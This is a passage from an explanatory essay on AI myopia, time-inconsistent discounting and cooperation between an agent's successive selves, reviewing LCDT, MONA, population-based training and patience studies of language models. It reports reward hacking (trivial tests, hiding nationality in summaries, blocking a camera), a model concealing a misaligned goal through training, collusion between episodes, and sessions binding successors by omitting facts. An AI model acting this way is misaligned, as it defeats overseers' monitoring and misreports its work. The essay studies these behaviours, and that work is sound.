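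An outsider who lasts longer than an episode could also connect the selves. Someone might offer today's stamp collector extra stamps in return for a reliable arrangement to pay that person tomorrow. The collector would then have a reason to make sure the money arrives, though it cares about nothing that happens tomorrow. The selves haven't merged, because tomorrow's self may pay for today's stamps and get nothing in return, but an observer would still see the system planning beyond its episode.

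### Adding the selves together

What would a merged agent want? The simplest answer gives each self an equal share and adds up the weights that the selves give to each reward. The self at date k gives a reward at a later date t the weight d(t − k), and selves that come after date t give it none. The merged weight on date t is therefore

W(t) = d(0) + d(1) + … + d(t − 1).

If the selves discount hyperbolically with k = 1, the first reward has a merged weight of 1, because only the first self cares about it. Four selves care about the fourth reward, so its weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. The table compares the merged weights with those of an agent whose first self has bound all the others.

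| Type | Bound: weights on dates 1, 2, 3, 4 | Merged: weights on dates 1, 2, 3, 4 | Merged weight on distant dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | Approaches 10 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 1, 1.5, 1.83, 2.08 | Grows slowly without limit |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 | 1, 1.45, 1.86, 2.22 | Approaches 5.5 |
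| Sliding horizon, H = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | Stays at 2 |
| Fixed end date, after date 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 0 |
| Strict episode myopia | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |

Merging extends the most short-sighted agents' concern for the future, whereas binding cuts it off. If strictly myopic selves merged with equal shares, the resulting agent would care equally about every episode, however distant. If the selves of an agent with a sliding horizon merged, the resulting agent would value all dates after the first few steps equally.

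Each self has reason to prefer binding its successors to merging with them. If it can make its successors keep its weights, it gets everything it wants, whereas in a merger it has to share control with the others. Merging is more likely when no self can bind the others for long, or when a self benefits from the restraint of earlier selves.

The selves also wouldn't necessarily agree to equal shares. In the button example, if there is a definite first self, any agreement in which some self refrains leaves at least one self worse off than if all had pressed. The first self gets +1 when everyone presses, and it has to press to do as well under an agreement. The second then starts with a loss of 10 and has to press to get back to −9, as does each self after it. Only selves that don't know their positions would all prefer the merged objective, since even with two selves the average payoff is −4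 if both press and 0 if neither does.

Merged objectives can also be unstable. At date 2, the first self is gone, and the remaining selves might add up their weights again without it. For hyperbolic selves, this changes the merged weights on dates 2 and 3 from 1.5 and 1.83 to 1 and 1.5. Their ratio changes, so the agent's preferences are inconsistent again, this time because it keeps favouring the future. The same happens to the merged exponential agent, even though its selves agreed before they merged. To avoid this, later selves have to keep counting the weights of selves that no longer exist. Of the six types in the table, only strict episode myopia gives the same result after every recount, because each self cares only about its own date. Its merged objective would therefore be the easiest to keep, although its selves have the least reason to merge.

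An agent that cares equally about all dates can postpone a reward forever. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, where stopping at step t earns t/(t + 1), a strictly myopic agent stops immediately and earns 1/2. If its selves merge with equal shares, the merged agent always gains by waiting one more step, so it never stops and earns nothing. The selves could avoid this by giving later selves smaller shares. If each strictly myopic self had a share nine-tenths as large as the previous self's, the merged agent would be an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9. How far ahead a merged agent looks therefore depends on how the selves divide the shares, which their original preferences don't determine.

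### Keeping the selves apart

A developer who wants a system to stay myopic has to stop its selves from cooperating in these ways. Demski ran into this problem while trying to define myopia. If the selves at different times can bargain and agree on improvements, they move towards full agency, and a myopic agent can no longer be distinguished from an ordinary one. Demski concluded that a definition of myopia can't be combined with a decision theory under which agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

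Xu and Hubinger propose looking for a "dumb decision theory" that would prevent such cooperation. An agent following it would

- always defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem;
- cheat on any deal that rests only on agents predicting one another, and be unable to commit itself in advance;
- never reason about which of several possible selves it might be;
- refuse every counterfactual mugging;
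- never turn itself into an agent that follows a different theory, or create one.

Causal decision theory satisfies the first, second and fourth conditions, and might satisfy the third. Xu and Hubinger think it fails the last condition, because causal reasoners would have reason to turn themselves into agents that cooperate.

This objection is weaker for strictly myopic agents, because Monday's self gains nothing by changing its successors unless the change raises Monday's reward. For example, another AI might inspect the agent's code on Monday and agree to help it that day only if it had become a cooperator. The change might then last into Tuesday and affect selves that had no part in the deal. A causal reasoner would still have no reason to cooperate with selves that acted before the change, because it cannot influence them.

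The third condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. One reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* pointed out that an agent could be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. It would need the much more specific belief that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged those humans. The reader doubted that anyone can yet control an AI's beliefs so precisely, and thought that doing so might be about as hard as aligning it. The reader was also uneasy about relying on an AI to stay foolish in a few respects while becoming more capable in all others. Someone suggested in reply that such an agent need not be foolish by its own standards, since it might see agents that cooperate across time as giving up reward for nothing. Training may also discourage such cooperation, since a self that helps other episodes scores lower in its own.

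*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a "lonely" version of causal decision theory, in which an agent assumes that its action can't influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones, but can still influence the rest of the world. Such an agent would see no point in rewarding, punishing or binding its later selves, or in modifying itself.

In one test in the post, an agent goes through training and then into use, but can't tell which stage it is in or remember what it has done. If it misbehaves in training, it gets 1 and the overseer stops it. If it first misbehaves in use, it gets 4, and if it never misbehaves, it gets 0. With one decision in each stage and a probability x of misbehaving each time, its expected payoff is x + 4x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 5/8. The post gives one third, which is the answer to a well-known puzzle with different payoffs. An agent following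 the best plan therefore gets through training unnoticed three times in eight. The lonely reasoner assumes that it can't affect what the overseer does, so it considers only the possibility that it is already in use. It misbehaves every time, so the developers catch it in training.

This safety makes the system considerably less useful. A lonely reasoner could not even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking has no effect on what people decide. The post suggests using it mainly to simulate other agents, where this limitation matters less. The method also works only if the system correctly identifies the agents in its model of the world. If it represents a person as a collection of physical parts, none of which is an agent, it is free to manipulate that person. It might also fail to recognise its later selves, for example if it thought of them only as a program that will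 be running on a server tomorrow.

Redwood Research suggests making the selves smaller instead. It calls actions "terminal allies" if they unconditionally work towards the same thing. All the actions in an episode are allies if the system wants reward for the whole episode, but the current action has no allies if the system wants only the reinforcement that action will receive. Collusion may be harder for the second kind of system, because a single action leaves little room to plan and carry out a conspiracy. However, Redwood Research thinks the arguments that collusion would be difficult are very fragile. Much of the reasoning behind an action could have been done earlier and stored, in which case even a very brief self would not have to work out why it should cooperate.

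## Does the model of successive selves fit AI systems produced by training?

In economists' models of successive selves, each self has preferences, compares its options and chooses the one it prefers. An AI system may do this too, but training has already selected the dispositions it acts on, and selection can produce behaviour that none of the selves would have chosen. For example, a system might give up reward in the current episode in a way that benefits later episodes, even though it does not care about them.

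### Copies instead of successors

After release, every conversation with a language model runs on the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If we count each conversation as a self, the selves are copies that receive different inputs. These copies fit Strotz's model better than people do in one way, because they all have the same dispositions and each treats its own present as the starting point, whereas people's discounting changes with age. If the copies discount future rewards in any way other than exponentially, they will have time-inconsistent preferences. Their similarity also makes evidential cooperation easier for them than for a person's younger and older selves.

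In other ways the model fits badly.

| What the models assume | What is typical of a language model | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selves act one after another | Many copies run at the same time | No copy comes early enough to bind all the others |
| Later selves can know what earlier ones did | A conversation often starts with no record of the others | Resolute plans and personal rules have nothing to build on |
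| A self affects later ones only by what it chooses to do to them or leave for them | During training, a self's score also changes the parameters of later ones | A self can shape its successors without meaning to |
| Each self starts with given preferences | Training selects the preferences | Behaviour can serve other selves although no self intends it |

To bind the others, a copy would have to change something they all share, such as the parameters, stored instructions or a common folder. Copies that run at the same time are more like players in a game than like an earlier self binding a later one.

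### What training gives credit for

In *Partial Agency*, Demski asks why short-sighted agents exist. Evolution, markets and machine learning all tend to maximize something. If such a process rewards an agent for only some of its effects, it seems unable to stop the agent from exploiting its other effects, and an agent that exploited all of them should do better and displace the rest. Demski therefore used to think that all agents are under pressure to become full agents.

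Demski tentatively answers that "learning is basically episodic." To learn, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent will return to a similar situation and can try again, however badly it has failed. It also tends to discount distant rewards, so events far enough ahead effectively belong to another episode.

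Demski explains the mechanism with a neural network that answers a series of questions. Suppose one pattern in the network gives a slightly worse answer to the first question, which lowers the score by 1, and this answer makes the second question easier, which raises the score by 10. Training credits the 10 points to whatever produced the good answer to the second question. A pattern that answers the second question just as well, but did not give the worse answer to the first, gets the same credit without losing the 1 point. Demski compares such patterns to parasites. Over many rounds they crowd out the pattern that gives the worse first answer, although the network as a whole then scores worse.

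This network is short-sighted because training rewards each answer separately, not because any part of it considered the future and decided to ignore it. A sacrifice can survive training only if the same pattern happens both to produce it and to receive the benefit. Reinforcement learning over a long episode is different, since it traces later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible. A system can therefore learn to cooperate with itself within an episode, but training penalises it for giving up reward in one episode to benefit a later one.

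Demski notes that learning might not produce a partial agent if the network comes to contain a planner that works out how to achieve its goals. Rival patterns in the network would then lack the information needed to exploit the planner's sacrifices, so training would keep improving the planner. The planner could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals. Demski's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that training builds far-sighted behaviour across episodes piece by piece, but it applies much less to a system that can already plan.

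### Selection over more than one episode

Some training processes compare systems over longer periods than the learning rule covers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how this affects very simple learners. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
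| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward, but cooperating adds 1 to the next one. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The learning rule gave no weight to future rewards, so the agent was supposed to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

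Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's learning rule still ignored the future. But learners that happened to cooperate tended to have higher rewards when they were compared, so the outer loop copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when the comparisons were frequent.

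The other test gave similar results. A learner had to predict two random numbers that were zero on average. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the current prediction worse but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary learners avoided doing this, while learners in an outer loop often did it.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step and so could not have favored those that looked further ahead. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step earlier, and is now receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. To test this, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. The agent gave no weight to future rewards and usually took the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it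 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

The arithmetic resembles evidential reasoning. Suppose that a fraction p of the agent's cooperative actions, and a fraction q of its defections, follow a cooperative action. Cooperating then gives an average reward of p − 1 and defecting gives q − 1/2, so cooperating looks better if p − q is more than 1/2. An evidential reasoner would make the same comparison before deciding whether to help its successor. The Q-learning program has no representation of a successor and makes the comparison by averaging its past rewards.

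As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifices benefited a different learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, but with ten learners and a comparison at every step it still reached as much as 20%. The remedy did not work in a third experiment, on a simulated news recommender. There, the outer loop made the recommender learn faster and predict clicks more accurately, but it also made the users' interests drift further and the mix of users who stayed change faster.

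These were toy systems, and in the prisoner's dilemma the whole policy was a single number. But AI developers also run outer loops by hand. If a company tries several versions of a training process and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied after a month, it selects for effects that last well beyond a single conversation. This process compares far fewer candidates than population-based training, and it is unclear whether it is strong enough to produce the same result.

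### When training stops, or the grader looks ahead

Training discourages sacrificing reward in one episode to help another only while it is still adjusting the parameters. After that, if a copy gives up reward to help another copy, no update makes later copies less likely to do the same. Training also could not discourage such sacrifices in situations that never came up during it, which might include a chance to cooperate with thousands of copies.

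Caring about later episodes might even raise a system's score in the current one. A strictly myopic system with a goal its trainers don't share pursues that goal immediately and loses reward, while a far-sighted one may hide the goal and score well. Evan Hubinger has argued that training could favour the far-sighted system, particularly if lengthening a system's horizon is easier than correcting its goal. How often this would happen is an open question.

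A grader who thinks about the long term can have a similar effect. Suppose a programmer scores each piece of code an AI writes by guessing how many users the code will attract over the next year. The AI gets its score immediately, so the episode is short. But to score well, it has to predict the programmer's forecast for the coming year, and it may learn to make such forecasts itself and plan around them. Its preferences could still be strictly myopic, since it may want only the programmer's approval today, even though an observer would see it working steadily towards next year's growth.

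### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a training method on this arrangement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. The reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step i to maximise

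r_i + γ · r_(i+1) + γ² · r_(i+2) + …,

where r_i is the reward at step i. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval of the action. The agent's foresight then comes from what the overseer expects to work, and not from what turned out to score well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model, an agent under MONA has no incentive to control any later state or reward, whereas an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

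They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

- **Writing code.** A language model first writes tests for a programming task, then writes a program and gets a reward for passing the tests. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. Under MONA it got lower measured rewards, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.
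- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
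- **Pushing boxes.** In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do so, and the MONA agent did not.

The first two settings have just two steps, so they are almost a direct test of successive selves. One self writes the tests or the summary, and the next uses them. Ordinary training rewards the first self for making the second's work easier, and the two learn to collude. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also trained the summary-writer with a decision-maker that could not learn. Comparing the runs, they found that ordinary training first produced a trick that needed little coordination, and later a better one that required both steps to learn the same code.

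In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows two selves learning to pass information, but gives little evidence that the monitor caused them to conceal it.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would have predicted, which is why Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. It stops working if approval depends on real outcomes. When they approved each loan summary according to how well a fixed model then decided on the loan, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality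 to that model. MONA removes a reward for long-term scheming, but a model might still scheme if it acquired the habit elsewhere.

A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examined the data the original team released for a neural network in the box-pushing world. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to cheating in none and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain most of the shortfall. The result leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can make a myopic agent both safe and useful.

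### Notes from one session to the next

Many AI agents can now save notes for use in later sessions. These notes do not by themselves make the episode longer. Redwood Research defines actions as belonging to the same episode if they share reward, so whether several sessions belong to one episode depends on how the developers score them.

Suppose that writing a careful note lowers one session's score by 1 and raises the next session's by 10. If training scores each session separately, it discourages the note, as it did the sacrifice in Demski's network. If it scores a whole chain of sessions by the final result, the chain is a single episode, and a strictly myopic agent could plan over weeks of work. An overseer could also approve of the note as soon as the session writes it, as in MONA. Each session would then help the next without giving any weight to the next session's score.

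Notes also provide the records that resolute plans and personal rules need, but these records weaken evidential cooperation. If later sessions treat the notes as instructions, a session can bind them by writing that a decision is final. It can also bind them by leaving out facts that would make them reconsider.

Notes could also undergo selection. If people or agents keep the notes that led to good results and delete the rest, the surviving notes will tend to help later sessions. This is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, except that it can run after release, when training no longer counteracts it.

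### Measuring the patience of language models

Several researchers have asked language models the questions about delayed rewards that economists ask people. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models chose between $1,000 now and an amount between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, its weight on rewards a year away is one half. The weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

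This is tentative evidence that larger models have time-inconsistent preferences. The smaller sum was always available immediately, so the experiment did not test whether a model's choice would change as both dates approached. The analysis also left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. And a model has no obvious use for $1,000, so its answers may just imitate those of people in its training text.

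The same study found that the more strongly larger models held their preferences, the worse they rated a future in which those preferences had reversed. A wish to keep its present preferences would lead a hyperbolic agent to freeze them. But the models were answering hypothetical questions, and the study does not conclude from their answers that current models resist change.

Other studies found less orderly results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra amount a model would get for waiting. For most models, including several that reason before answering, willingness to wait did not change with these as expected. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and found the models near the patient end. It estimated β and δ, the two parameters of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Four models had a δ above 1, which the study treats as a failure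 of reasoning. An agent with such a δ prefers later rewards, but if its β is 1, its selves still agree about every pair of dates. Google's Gemini had a median β of 1.13, which does imply disagreement between selves. An agent with a β above 1 gives its present less weight than its earlier selves would like, so it keeps putting off rewards, like Strotz's miser.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found that models were more patient than people. On a standard questionnaire, people had a hyperbolic discount rate k of about 0.013 per day, while the models' k was below 0.005. At these rates, $100 in a month is worth about $72 now to a person and at least $87 to a model. One small model became more impatient when it wrote out its reasoning, while a somewhat larger one became more patient.

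They also gave thirty models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum would meet. With a deadline, the best models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time. A small model called Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options, so it hardly makes sense to ask which discount function such a model has.

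Outsiders can also change a model's patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues more than tripled Qwen3-4B's odds of giving long-term answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when prompted to think of the future. Copies of a model that share all their parameters may therefore have different discount functions if their prompts differ.

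### Twenty minutes with a marshmallow

In most of these studies, researchers ask each question once. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tracked models' choices over repeated steps. Their experiment adapts the marshmallow test of children's self-control. At each of twenty steps, a model can either eat one marshmallow and end the game, or wait. If it waits until the end, it gets two. In 84,540 runs with eight mostly small or older models, the model ate early in about one in six runs, and at the first opportunity in about 6%.

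Discounting does not predict the apparent reversal of preferences in the remaining early eaters, who chose to wait at least once before giving up. With n steps to go, an agent waits if 2 · d(n) is more than 1. Because n shrinks at each step, the two marshmallows become more attractive the longer the agent has waited. Any agent whose weights fall with delay should therefore either eat immediately or wait until the end. For the gym-goer, the unpleasantness of exercise weighs more as it approaches, whereas here the single marshmallow is equally close at every step.

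Chance may explain many of the late failures. The models chose their words partly at random, and an agent with a 1% chance of eating at each step has an 18% chance of eating within twenty steps. At any given step, the odds of eating were more than eight times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. Models that ate early tended to mention cravings, while those that ate later more often mentioned tiredness or weighed costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people describe self-control, rather than running out of some resource.

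A better test would ask the model to choose between two future rewards, then ask again once the nearer one is available. It would also let the model lock in its first choice for a small price, as the bank in the Philippines did with its customers. Experiments in which language models can pay to bind their later selves are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether any current model is sophisticated in the economists' sense.

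### Patient agents that forecast badly

An agent can look short-sighted without caring any less about the future. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that values rewards equally at all dates but can only guess how good later ones will be. Its guesses are right on average, but they get noisier the further ahead it looks. A sensible agent therefore moves each guess towards what such rewards are usually worth, and moves it further the noisier it is.

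Suppose that rewards of this kind are worth zero on average, with a variance of V, and that the variance of the noise grows by N with each step of delay. By the standard rule for combining a prior expectation with a noisy signal, the agent's estimate of a reward t steps away is on average the true value multiplied by

D(t) = 1/(1 + (N/V) · t).

This is the hyperbolic discount function with k = N/V. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who knew nothing about the noise and assumed the agent was discounting would recover exactly this function from the agent's choices.

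If N equals V, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Offered 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, the agent tends to plan on Monday to wait and then take the 16 on Tuesday, as the naive hyperbolic discounter does. But it would refuse a contract that forced it to wait, because it expects to know more on Tuesday and wants to decide then. It has no reason to choose the freezing that a sophisticated hyperbolic agent would choose, because its selves already share the same goal.

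This agent becomes more patient as its forecasts improve. In the example, it tends to wait on Tuesday once N/V falls below 7/8. If N/V falls to 0.1, it values the 30 at about 27 a day ahead. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled foraging. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to show less discounting when it is measured, although this could have other causes.

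An observer could distinguish the two kinds of agent by how they value distant rewards. True discounting shrinks every reward towards zero, while poor forecasting shrinks it towards the average. Suppose the average is 1 and N/V is 0.1. From ten steps away, the poor forecaster's average estimate is 2 for a reward of 3 and 3/4 for a reward of 1/2, so the smaller reward looks better from a distance than up close. The observer could also give the agent better information about the future and see whether it becomes more patient, or offer it a lock and see whether it pays for it.

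An AI system with long-term goals and poor foresight would act like a myopic one in tests and show no sign of wanting to change itself. A more capable version would then plan further ahead without any bargaining between selves or any change in its preferences. The measurements of language models don't settle whether any of them fit this description. Questions about fixed sums of money require little forecasting, and the two models that wrote out their reasoning moved in opposite directions.

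### Why watching a myopic system says little about its successor

Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, we could not predict what a truly myopic system would do if it came to care about the long term, even if we knew it was myopic and had watched it for as long as we liked. Their theorems concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's values from its behavior. They assume that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, in a precise mathematical sense, and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

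Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take nothing and move to a second room, where it automatically receives a reward of X. A strictly myopic agent whose episodes last a single step compares 1 with 0 whatever X is, so we would learn nothing about X however often we watched it choose. An agent with the same values that also cared about the next step would compare 1 with X. It would take the 1 if X were 0 and move to the second room if X were 100.

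One of the theorems covers any two discount functions that give different weights to the next step, such as the 0 and 1 in this example. For any set of values the agent might have, there is another set that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The theorem requires only that the agent's actions make some difference to where it ends up, which is true in almost every environment.

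The other theorem covers discount functions that differ only after the next step. For example, an agent with a sliding horizon of two steps and an agent that cares equally about all dates both give the next step full weight. For this pair, Skalse and Abate prove only that the difference is hidden in some environments, so we might learn enough in others. Both theorems hold whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

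Besides watching a system in one environment, developers could offer the myopic agent a choice between X and 1, with both available immediately, and see which it takes. This works for any outcome they think to test and can offer as an immediate reward. It is harder for outcomes that exist only on a large scale or after a long time, such as control over a company, and those are the outcomes that a long-horizon successor could pursue but its myopic predecessor could not.
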